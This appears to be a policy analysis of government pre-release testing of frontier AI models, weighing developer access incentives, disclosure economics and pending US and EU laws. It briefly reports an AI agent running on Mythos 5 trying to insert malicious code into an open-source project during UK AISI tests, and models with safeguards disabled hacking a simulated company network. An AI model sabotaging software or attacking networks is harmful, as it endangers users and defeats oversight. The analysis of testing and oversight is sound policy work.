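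The shutdown order gave other developers less assurance that they could safely help a tester that had no power. CAISI was still only an adviser in June, but its parent department shut down the model anyway. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, pointed out that the department acted before the testing process in the June executive order could have started, which made it harder to predict how the administration would use what it learned from tests. Developers would have had good reason to distrust CAISI after this.

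### Whether the order interrupted British testing

The order's terms covered UK AISI, because they barred foreign governments as well as foreign companies and individuals, and made no public exception for testers. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. On 16 June the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide. The relief of 26 June went to US organisations, so it wouldn't have helped the institute.

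UK AISI therefore probably lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for up to 18 days, but neither the institute nor Anthropic is known to have confirmed it. Testers sometimes use a separate channel from customers, and Anthropic might have kept one open with the US government's permission. The institute may also have kept access to an older model. Some early users retained Mythos Preview, the April version, throughout the ban, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

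Any interruption to UK AISI's access was over by July. That month, UK AISI tested AI agents with internet access and caught one, running on Mythos 5, trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic had therefore resumed deep access for a foreign tester within weeks of an order that had barred foreigners from the model.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed without being ordered to, and delayed the full public launch.

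This is closer to a capability line than the Fable 5 order was, because the government was concerned about what the model could do rather than a flaw in its safeguards. After the order against Anthropic, an administration official had already described a rough line to Axios, under which any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. The official didn't say how anyone would measure that level. A person familiar with the matter called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime".

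OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Altman's objection supports the milder form of the first view, that developers accept a judgment about their models but resist the consequence. It also suggests that the kind of consequence matters. If a tester ruled that a launch must wait until the developer added safeguards, the developer could then sell to anyone it liked. In June the government was choosing who could buy, which gives officials more influence over a company's business and more room for favouritism.

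The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August may have answered this objection or made it worse. The June executive order gave developers a part in choosing the early partners. But the framework's text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders can't check whether a developer can reject a partner the government proposes, or whether officials may use a test result to justify another export order. A safe harbour from such orders would matter a lot to a developer that had watched the Fable 5 case.

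### Who lent models after June

No developer is known to have refused to lend CAISI a model in the second half of 2026, or to have ended its agreement. A refusal would be the clearest evidence that penalties drive developers away. Two sources familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had. Anthropic had given US testing bodies access to Mythos 5.1 by the time it launched the model on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

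The record doesn't show how long CAISI had each model or whether the safeguards were off. CAISI's own publications couldn't supply those details, because White House officials had told it to pause its public reports while they put the June order into effect, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports. A developer could also have moved its best access from CAISI to the NSA under the new framework, so that CAISI lost that access while the US government as a whole kept it.

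More is publicly known about testing in Britain. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release, with the company's cyber classifiers, one of the model's main protections, turned off. OpenAI gave UK AISI this access even though the government had restricted the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. ITPro called this the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, though Anthropic had reportedly released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving the institute any time to test it.

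In July UK AISI watched an agent built on Mythos 5 misbehave badly, and in September Anthropic withheld the next version. By late September, a reported White House request that US testers see new models before British ones explained this better than the predicted withdrawal did. According to Politico, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a senior official's statement that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The companies didn't confirm the request.

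That explanation is incomplete, because a policy that applied to every new model should also have covered GPT-6 Astra, which launched in the same week as Mythos 5.1 and which UK AISI tested before launch. US testers may have finished with Astra sooner. The American-only release of Mythos 5.1 doesn't fully explain the difference either. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations, and UK AISI was still allowed to test it.

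Another possibility is that Anthropic was more anxious than OpenAI to stay on good terms with Washington after two of its models were shut down in June. If so, a penalty did reduce a tester's access, but that tester was a British institute that had imposed no penalty. There is no direct evidence for this, and Anthropic may have had commercial or security reasons that it hasn't made public.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested checking whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached UK AISI before release, a sensible way to tell a single decision from a policy. That model, Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the reported White House request covered the new models from both companies. The result is therefore better evidence of American policy than of Anthropic's attitude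 to the tester.

The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and UK AISI resumed testing the latest models. It isn't clear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Access returned when the White House changed its position, which is strong evidence that the White House, more than the developers, had been limiting it.

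In December OpenAI was still giving UK AISI deep access. On 1 December the institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, broke into a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

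This result is very close to the finding imagined in the earlier examples, in which a model takes over a company network without human help. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the testers had intended. Even so, the result is about as alarming as published cyber results get, and it led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to review their risk assessments. OpenAI had lent its models to a tester that could embarrass it but couldn't delay a launch. The first view predicts that OpenAI would do this, so the tests can't show what it would do if UK AISI could rule on capability lines.

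### What the record could be hiding

The access record after June does not fit well with the simple prediction that developers will stop giving testers access once findings have consequences. But the record is very short, since one government restricted two developers in the same month and only a handful of major launches followed. One refusal by Google or xAI in 2027 would change this assessment considerably.

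The bigger problem is that cooperation in these months may not have been fully voluntary. After the Fable 5 order, the person who called it a licensing regime told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Export experts told Reuters that the order's legal basis was shaky, because people use an AI model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. Anthropic still complied the same night and negotiated. It was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and had little to gain from a second. A developer in that position would take a large risk by refusing to lend CAISI its next model, even if the agreement allowed it to refuse.

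If fear kept developers cooperating, the American government may be able to impose penalties and keep its access to models, at least for a while. Britain couldn't count on the same result. It is a much smaller customer, and in September it lost access to at least one model because of a decision made in Washington. Britain's tester has never tried to delay a launch, and if it did, it would rely much more on developers' goodwill than the American government would.

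UK AISI's record is a more useful comparison. If the June penalties had made developers wary of all government testers, they would probably have pulled back from UK AISI too, since it shares work with its American counterpart. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to Astra without classifiers, which suggests that the penalties had no such effect, or that the benefits of the institute's work outweighed the worry.

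A loss of candour would be the hardest to detect. An Anthropic engineer who suspected a new weakness in a model might have mentioned it to CAISI in May, when the worst result was some extra work. After June, the engineer might ask a lawyer first, or answer only the questions CAISI asks. The company could still provide the model on time, with its safeguards off and staff in the room, and every public measure of access would look the same. CAISI's testers might notice more guarded conversations, but they would have little to compare them with when a new model arrived, and they no longer publish their evaluations.

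A shorter testing window would be easier to see, but interpreting it would require a baseline. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the Commerce Department issued its order, so the order can't have caused the compressed testing window that Charlie Maynard complained of in July. If UK AISI or CAISI reports a rushed test of a later model, the rush could be a reaction to the June penalties or just the usual hurry before a launch.

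UK AISI plans to run Zero Energy on models from other companies, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Those developers now know how bad the published result could look, and they will have to decide whether to turn off their safeguards for the test.

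## What is known about penalties and disclosure

A simple calculation can show what would determine a developer's response to a tester with the power to rule on whether a model has crossed a capability line. Economists have studied when firms reveal bad news about themselves, and American regulators have spent decades trying to get firms to disclose it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a developer measures costs and benefits in days of sales. Full testing brings a benefit, B, of 10, mostly in security fixes and government knowledge, and has a cost, C, of 2 in staff time. The test has a 20% chance, p, of finding that the model has crossed a capability line. That finding has a chance, q, of delaying the launch, and a delay causes a loss, L, of 100. These figures are invented.

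On average, the developer gains B − C − pqL from lending its model, or 8 − 20q, where q is the share of adverse findings that lead to a delay. If the tester only advises, q is zero and the developer gains 8. The gain stays positive as long as q is below 0.4, so the developer would keep volunteering its models to a tester with some real power if fewer than four in ten adverse findings led to a delay.

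At q = 0.6, the developer loses 4 on average by taking the test. It will refuse unless it would lose more than 4 by refusing, perhaps through missed government contracts or bad publicity.

Suppose a law requires the developer to give at least 30% of the full depth of access, and that the benefits, the losses and the chance of detection all shrink in proportion. The developer then loses 1.2 on average by giving the minimum and still loses 4 by giving full access. If the penalty for refusal is more than 1.2, the developer obeys the law by giving the minimum. But the tester then finds a crossed line in only 6% of models instead of 20%. Six in ten of those findings lead to a delay, so the tester delays 3.6% of launches.

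A tester with no power would still have full access and find the 20%. If developers chose to act on more than 18% of its findings, by waiting or adding safeguards, this tester would protect the public more often than the tester with power and shallow access.

| Arrangement | Access | Models found over the line | Launches delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester only advises, and developers act on 18% of findings | Full | 20% | 3.6% |
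| 39% of findings lead to delay, and access is voluntary | Full | 20% | 7.8% |
| 60% of findings lead to delay, and access is voluntary | None | 0% | 0% |
| 60% of findings lead to delay, and the law requires 30% depth | 30% | 6% | 3.6% |
| 60% of findings lead to delay, and the law requires full depth | Full | 20% | 12% |

The last row assumes that the developer loses more than 4 by refusing. Without an effective law, the best result in the table comes from a tester whose findings lead to delay just less often than the developer's limit. That tester delays more than twice as many launches as the stricter tester with shallow access. But a government would struggle to aim for that limit because it doesn't know what a test is worth to each developer.

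### What the answer depends on

The developer's decision to volunteer depends most on the cost of a delay. If a delay cost less than 40 days of sales, the developer would volunteer even if every adverse finding led to a delay. A ruling that kept a product off the market for 18 days, as the June order did with Fable 5, would leave the developer with an average gain of more than 4 days of sales.

The calculation also assumes that the test causes every delay. If half the dangers would be found without it, as the Fable 5 bypass was, and would delay the product just as long, the developer's limit rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

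The 18% figure depends on how quickly testers find dangers. If quick automated tests catch most of them, the first 30% of testing might find 70% of the crossed lines. A developer that gave only the minimum would get 30% of the benefit for 70% of the risk, and would lose 6 on average. It would lose only 4 by giving full access, so the legal minimum would do no harm. But if dangers emerge only after weeks of expert work, the first 30% of testing might find only a tenth of them. The developer would willingly give that much access without any law, and the tester would delay 1.2% of launches. A powerless tester with full access would do better if developers acted on just 6% of its findings.

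UK AISI's experience partly supports both possibilities. A typical Zero Energy run took less than a day with the safeguards off, but the most alarming models require weeks of specialist work.

The comparison also assumes that developers do nothing about a finding unless the tester with power makes them. If they also acted voluntarily on that tester's findings, a tester without power would need them to act on just over 20% of its own, so dropping the assumption changes little. The share of findings that developers act on voluntarily is unknown, and it probably falls sharply as acting becomes more burdensome.

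### When silence looks like bad news

The developer refused at q = 0.6 because refusing carried no penalty. It could carry one if customers took a refusal as a sign that the model was dangerous.

The economist Sanford Grossman showed in 1981 how this suspicion can force every firm to disclose. Suppose four developers know their models' chances of being over the line, which are 5%, 20%, 35% and 60%. If all four keep quiet, customers assume the average, 30%, so the two safest developers gain by proving that their models are safer. Customers then assume 47.5% for the two still silent, so the developer at 35% discloses too. Customers can now infer that the last silent developer has the riskiest model. If developers could count on customers to reason like this, they would submit to tests without a law requiring it.

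*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that the argument fails if some firms have nothing to reveal. Customers can't distinguish a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test. A firm with a moderately bad result can therefore stay silent and benefit from the better average of the firms that never tested. Customers will still be suspicious of it, but less than they should be.

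Some customers may not be suspicious at all. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* shows in a model that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe weakens firms' incentive to disclose and raises profits on both the safer and the less safe products.

AI developers have further reasons not to worry about staying silent. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has withheld a model, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The customers in these theories avoid a dangerous product because it might hurt them, but a company that buys a model to write software has little to fear from the model's ability to hack hospitals, and may even see that ability as a sign of quality.

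A large public buyer could make silence more expensive for a developer by refusing to buy untested models, which is close to what OpenAI proposed for federal agencies. In the calculation, this would be enough if the lost business cost the developer a little over 4 days of sales.

### Lower penalties for those who own up

Governments can also encourage disclosure by setting a lower penalty for those who report themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider people who have done something harmful and can either report it and pay a fixed penalty or stay silent and risk a larger one. They report if the fixed penalty is no higher than the average penalty for silence. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, silence costs $200,000 on average, so a firm will report itself if the penalty for doing so is $200,000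 or less.

A lower penalty of exactly $200,000 for firms that confess doesn't encourage more harm, because the harmful act costs them the same on average whether or not they confess. It also saves the government money, since investigators only need to examine firms that haven't confessed. Firms that dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty.

But leniency persuades people to report their own violations only if they expect harsher treatment if they don't. Kaplow and Shavell presume that this is why firms report. They cite the American law on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself.

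Suppose a developer knows that its model is over a capability line. If it admits this before launch, the launch is delayed and it loses 100 days of sales. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the danger later and the government shuts the product down, which would lose it 200 days of sales. Silence loses 40 days of sales on average, so the developer keeps quiet. The government could make disclosure the better choice by raising the chance of discovery above 50%, or by reducing the loss from disclosure to below 40 days of sales.

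Governments can reduce the penalty for disclosure much more easily when it is a fine than when it is a delayed launch. They can waive a fine without making anyone less safe. A delay is meant to keep a dangerous model off the market, so shortening it to reward honesty would defeat much of its purpose. The theory is therefore a good argument for protecting developers from punishment over what they disclose, as the safe harbours in some AI bills do, but a weak one for letting them launch on time.

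It better supports raising the chance of discovery. Testers can use most released products as any customer can, and CAISI already tests some models after release. If CAISI focused that testing on models that developers had declined to share, a developer would gain less by refusing. Its testers would probably still have to get past the models' safeguards, and they would find any danger only after the public had the model.

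### The choice not to find out

Developers often don't know whether a model has crossed a capability line until somebody tests it properly. A developer that expects trouble from a bad result may decide not to test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm sells a product of unknown harmfulness and can pay to find out how harmful it is. Firms learn less when they must tell customers whatever they find than when they may keep quiet.

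An example with invented profits shows why. Suppose a firm earns 25 if customers know its product is safe, 1 if they know it is dangerous, and 9 if they know only that the two are equally likely. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests earns 13 on average and a firm that doesn't earns 9, so the test is worth 4.

With voluntary disclosure, a firm announces a good result and hides a bad one, so customers become suspicious of silent firms. If half of all firms test, a silent firm earns about 5.4. A firm that tests earns either 25 or 5.4, an average of about 15.2, while one that doesn't test earns 5.4, so the test is worth nearly 10. A firm that would have to pay 6 for the test will run it under the voluntary rule and skip it under the compulsory one.

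Compulsory disclosure makes the firms that test reveal more, but fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could find no simple condition that determines which is better. This result holds if firms are liable only for negligence. If firms must compensate customers for all harm, customers no longer care about the risk, and the two rules lead to the same outcome.

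Their case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for capability lines than for ordinary products. In their model, the public benefits from the extra tests because more firms discover that their products are safe and say so. Governments, however, test AI models mainly to find dangers, which are what firms would hide. But the firms in the model can't improve a product after testing it, whereas an AI developer that privately finds a flaw can often fix it. Extra private testing is therefore more valuable for AI than the model implies when the danger can be fixed, and less valuable when it can't.

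Polinsky and Shavell also point out that compulsory disclosure would have no such drawback if the government could fully control how much firms learn. Existing rules control this only narrowly. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and needn't test whether the smoke is toxic.

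A government tester with its own staff and full access avoids much of this problem, because the developer no longer decides whether the test takes place. But the developer still decides what to investigate during the months of development before the tester arrives. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but it could be serious, because developers know their models best and often tell outside testers where to look.

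Kolt and colleagues suggest several remedies, two of which would penalize developers for staying out. Under one, only developers that contributed safety information would receive other developers' information. Under the other, developers would put down a bond and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. If UK AISI held a bond worth 5 days of sales, the developer in the calculation would lend its model even at q = 0.6, because it would lose 4 days of sales by lending and 5 by refusing. But a developer that foresaw this would never pay the bond. A government would have to collect it while its tester still only advised, or get all the developers to commit together.

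### How regulators get firms to talk

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) studied how American regulators obtain information that firms would prefer to keep private. Its game theory, case histories and anonymous interviews are good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often it does.

They start by noting that information from one firm can lead to rules for the whole industry, so its firms share an interest in silence. In their simplest game, two firms get 10 each if both keep quiet and 6 each if both talk. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Neither has a reason to talk first. But if one could get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because new rules would hurt its rival more, it will talk, and the other should then talk too.

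This happened with aerosol sprays in the 1970s. Manufacturers jointly resisted a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellant gases that damage the ozone layer, until S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. The company had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its products, so a ban would hurt it less than its competitors. Its announcement showed the government that a ban was feasible.

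Frontier developers differ in similar ways. A developer with unusually good safeguards might welcome a finding that models of a certain ability need them, and a tester may need access to only one such developer's models to learn what the whole industry can do. That access doesn't help much with a danger found only in a rival's model, because only the rival can let testers use it.

Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for a willing source of information before they compel anyone, since compulsion creates an adversarial relationship that is hard to repair. Demands for information can also be politically unpopular, and a regulator has to know what to ask for because firms rarely volunteer more than that. An incomplete answer is also very hard to detect, unlike a complete refusal. For example, the drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell Oraflex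 in the United States, and the drug reportedly caused about 50 American deaths before the company withdrew it.

An AI tester can examine the product itself, so it depends less on the developer's honesty. But it still needs the developer's staff to explain odd results and mention weaknesses that nobody asked about, and a law can't easily compel that. However, firms that continually deal with an agency have more reason to stay credible with it, and these include developers with several launches a year.

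Purely voluntary requests have had mixed results. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed about 1,800 water systems in 2000, 69% responded, and the rate was 90% among the small systems that its consultants visited. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency asked several dozen chemical plants to let it inspect their security, which it had little power to demand, and only a few cooperated. The plants had much more sensitive information to protect than the water systems did, so they are the closer match for a developer lending an unreleased model, although UK AISI and CAISI have had more success with developers than the EPA had with the plants.

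### Reports and certificates in aviation

American aviation is the best-known case of separating reporting from enforcement. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of safety problems, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. A pilot can therefore report a mistake to an agency that has no power to punish pilots.

The number of reports alone doesn't show that this separation works, because nobody knows how many of them the enforcer would have received anyway. The comparison with AI is also weak. A pilot usually reports a past event, so the authorities can learn from the report without taking anything away from the pilot, but a developer that lends an unreleased model puts its launch at risk.

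Anonymity is also harder to provide for frontier developers than for pilots, because there are only a handful of them. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may be able to identify the developer from the tests a report describes. They think government bodies with good security should get the developers' names anyway, and would withhold them mainly from other developers and outside experts.

Testing AI models before release is more like certifying new aircraft than like aviation's protected reporting, and certification is compulsory. Manufacturers must submit extensive test results before the Federal Aviation Administration will certify a design as safe, as Coglianese and colleagues describe. Protected reports help the industry learn from mistakes, but they don't decide whether a new aircraft may fly. People who cite aviation as a reason to keep AI testers powerless leave out compulsory certification.

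### Amnesties in environmental regulation

American law requires chemical companies to give the EPA their scientific studies of toxic substances, and courts can fine a company up to $25,000 a day for each violation. The agency later set up a five-year amnesty that waived penalties for companies that turned in studies they had failed to disclose. Companies turned in 11,000 of these studies, according to Coglianese and colleagues.

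The result fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory well, since firms faced a threat under the law and the amnesty gave them a cheap way to avoid it. It also shows how much firms can withhold despite a legal duty when an agency has no way of knowing what they have. But some companies said they had withheld studies only because the old rules were ambiguous, and that new guidance had since clarified them. If so, clearer rules account for some of the 11,000, but there was no comparison group to show how many.

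The amnesty is better evidence of whether AI developers would share old test results than of whether they would lend new models. Once the EPA had waived the penalties, a company could send in a study from its files at little immediate cost. An AI developer might well hand over past results on the same terms, but waiving fines would not reduce the 100 days of sales it could lose by lending its next model.

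The EPA has also used leniency to get information that didn't exist yet. When neighbours of large livestock farms complained of health problems, the agency negotiated with the farms to install air monitors, and reportedly offered them amnesty for any breach of the Clean Air Act that the monitors revealed. This case is much more like a model test, because the farms would have been agreeing to a measurement without knowing the result. The offer shows that the EPA thought amnesty was needed, but not whether the farms would have refused the monitors without it.

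Other programmes reward firms for giving officials access. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, exempts employers from routine inspections if they have a strong safety record and pass a rigorous review. By 2004 more than 1,000 sites had joined, and a similar EPA scheme had over 300. Officials said they had learned useful things about how members managed risk. But a firm with a poor record had no reason to apply and wouldn't have qualified. An AI tester that offered lighter treatment in return for deep access would probably attract mostly developers that expected to pass.

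In most of these cases, firms were more open when fewer people could see what they said. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that complete transparency would reduce what governments can learn from firms, and that the law must allow some secrecy while guarding against abuse. In one study they cite, agencies changed 16 proposed rules before issuing them. Informal political contacts led to changes in 14 of these rules, while new evidence from public comments substantially influenced only one.

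A developer may well be franker with CAISI now that CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations. But this secrecy also makes it less risky for a developer to refuse access, because customers can hold a refusal against it only if they hear about it. A tester could reduce this conflict by publishing the name of every model it received before release, with the date and depth of access, while keeping the detailed findings confidential.

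## What a legal duty to give access can secure

A legal duty makes it unlawful for a developer to refuse a test, but it doesn't change the developer's reasons for refusing. If a finding can delay a launch, the developer still benefits when the tester finds nothing, and it can make that more likely by giving the tester less time and help. Mandated access therefore mostly shifts the tradeoff from whether testers get a model to how well they can test it. How much this matters depends on which parts of a good test the law can enforce.

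### What a law can and can't compel

A waiting period is the easiest requirement to enforce. If the law forbids a launch until 30 days after the testers get the model, a launch on day 20 clearly breaks it. Access to a working model is nearly as easy to enforce, because the testers can tell whether they can run it, and a court can order the developer to hand it over. The order could cover a version with the safeguards switched off.

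The developer might still give testers one version and launch another. Charlie Maynard complained that UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5. A law can reduce this problem by requiring a new test after any large change, though someone then has to define "large".

Testers can easily demand documents, but they can't easily tell whether any are missing. The EPA, for example, received 11,000 previously undisclosed studies when it offered an amnesty. A precise demand, such as one for the results of every cyberattack test since January, leaves less room for omissions than a demand for all relevant information.

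Early warning is harder to compel. Testers need to know weeks ahead what kind of model is coming so that they can build suitable tasks, but a developer may not know its own launch date. A law can instead tie notice to the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations or the developer learns that it will. The Commission then knows that a powerful model is coming but learns little from the notice about what the model can do.

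A law can also require a company's engineer to meet with the testers for four weeks, but it can't make the engineer helpful. In 2025 OpenAI built special versions of its system for UK AISI and met the institute's testers about once a week. An engineer who attended only because of a court order could answer every question truthfully and never mention that the testers had set up the model's tools badly, a mistake that would make the model look less capable than it was.

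Candour about weak points is the hardest to compel, because nobody can prove that an engineer had a hunch. Suppose one of the developer's engineers suspected in January that the model in the earlier example could take over a company network. If she doesn't tell the testers, they may spend two weeks on biology before trying the network attacks they would otherwise have tried on the first day. Whistleblower protection would help if the company were hiding a known danger, but it would seldom lead an engineer to report a mere suspicion. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025 and that the committee has not met to amend it and vote on it.

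A law that applies at release doesn't cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. Before a regulator can test such a model, it has to learn that the model exists, usually from the developer.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. In June, Gottheimer said that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm", according to *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*. He doesn't claim that voluntary access has failed so far.

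The NSA would do the testing, under rules that the Commerce Department would write with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials. According to MeriTalk, before releasing a model or a substantially modified version of it, developers would have to give the agency the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

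The NSA would in effect also make the ruling, since a developer could generally launch only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. In the network example, the NSA could tell the developer to add safeguards, and the developer would have to add them before launching.

The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Going by UK AISI's 2024 timings, most of the specialist work wouldn't fit into the first 30 days, but the extension would allow time for it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

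That protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it also lets developers benefit from delays. Suppose a developer delivers its model on the first day, takes ten days to get it running on the NSA's classified computers, and takes another week to answer the first questions. It has then used up more than half of the agency's initial 30 days without refusing anything. The Commerce Department could prevent this by starting the 30 days only when the NSA has everything it needs, if the final law allowed such a rule.

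New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* says the NSA would have "full access", which could mean unlimited queries, the model's weights, or anything in between. Neither that article nor MeriTalk's mentions a penalty for withholding a model or a way to appeal a recommendation. American courts can generally review a federal agency's final decisions, so a developer would probably have some way to object, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the review of the model.

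### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would separate testing from judging. Federally licensed private firms, called independent verification organisations, would assess the largest developers, and the secretary of commerce could restrict a dangerous model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July.

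A developer would have to hire a verifier if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet both thresholds. The verifier could demand access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer could set security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

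This last rule would help address shallow access. A tester with a voluntary agreement may keep quiet about poor terms because it wants to be invited back. Under the bill, the verifier would have to disclose poor terms, and the government would get the verifier's report at the same time as the developer.

The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This question is broader and vaguer than whether a model has crossed a capability line. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. The bill provides no appeal against the verifier's opinion, but the opinion wouldn't stop a launch by itself.

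The assessments would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. Developers above a lower size threshold would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This goes further than a law that applies only at release, but the developer would write the summary itself.

The bill has two gaps that matter for testing before release. It has no waiting period, so a developer could launch a model between two reports. The new under secretary of commerce for AI security could order an extra assessment at any time, but the developer wouldn't have to delay the launch for it. The bill also gives government testers no right to the model itself, so CAISI would still depend on its voluntary agreements.

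A developer that refused a verifier access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. That is a small amount for the largest companies, since a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 1% of its daily revenue to the fine for one violation. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. This is probably the stronger threat, because even a company that could budget for the fines couldn't sensibly keep defying a judge.

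If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets a high bar for such a risk. A single incident would have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use in two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
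2. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

Anyone who defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the defiance was wilful. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but could choose the hearing officer. The developer could take a final order to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court there. It couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

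If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic would have known what it had to do to get Fable 5 back, because the bill requires every order to state the conditions for lifting it. The right to a hearing might not have helped much, because the June order lasted about 18 days and the secretary could have taken longer than that just to decide the appeal.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection against a repeat of June, when the government used an export order. But the government could say it was acting for another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign governments, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

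Developers would still have reason to be guarded with a verifier, because its most serious findings would go straight to someone who could stop the product. But the verifier would have reason to keep looking for weaknesses. If a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the verifier could lose its licence, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

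The bill may change a lot before it becomes law, if it ever does. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Even if the new Democratic majorities pass it, President Trump could veto it.

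### The EU's powers and the case of Mythos

The EU already has such a power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Article 92 powers can be used when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.

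Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty for a single violation would take about four years to reach that sum. The developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission, which the AI Office is part of, can also rule that a developer must restrict or withdraw a model.

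| | American AI Security Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA | Licensed private verifiers | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
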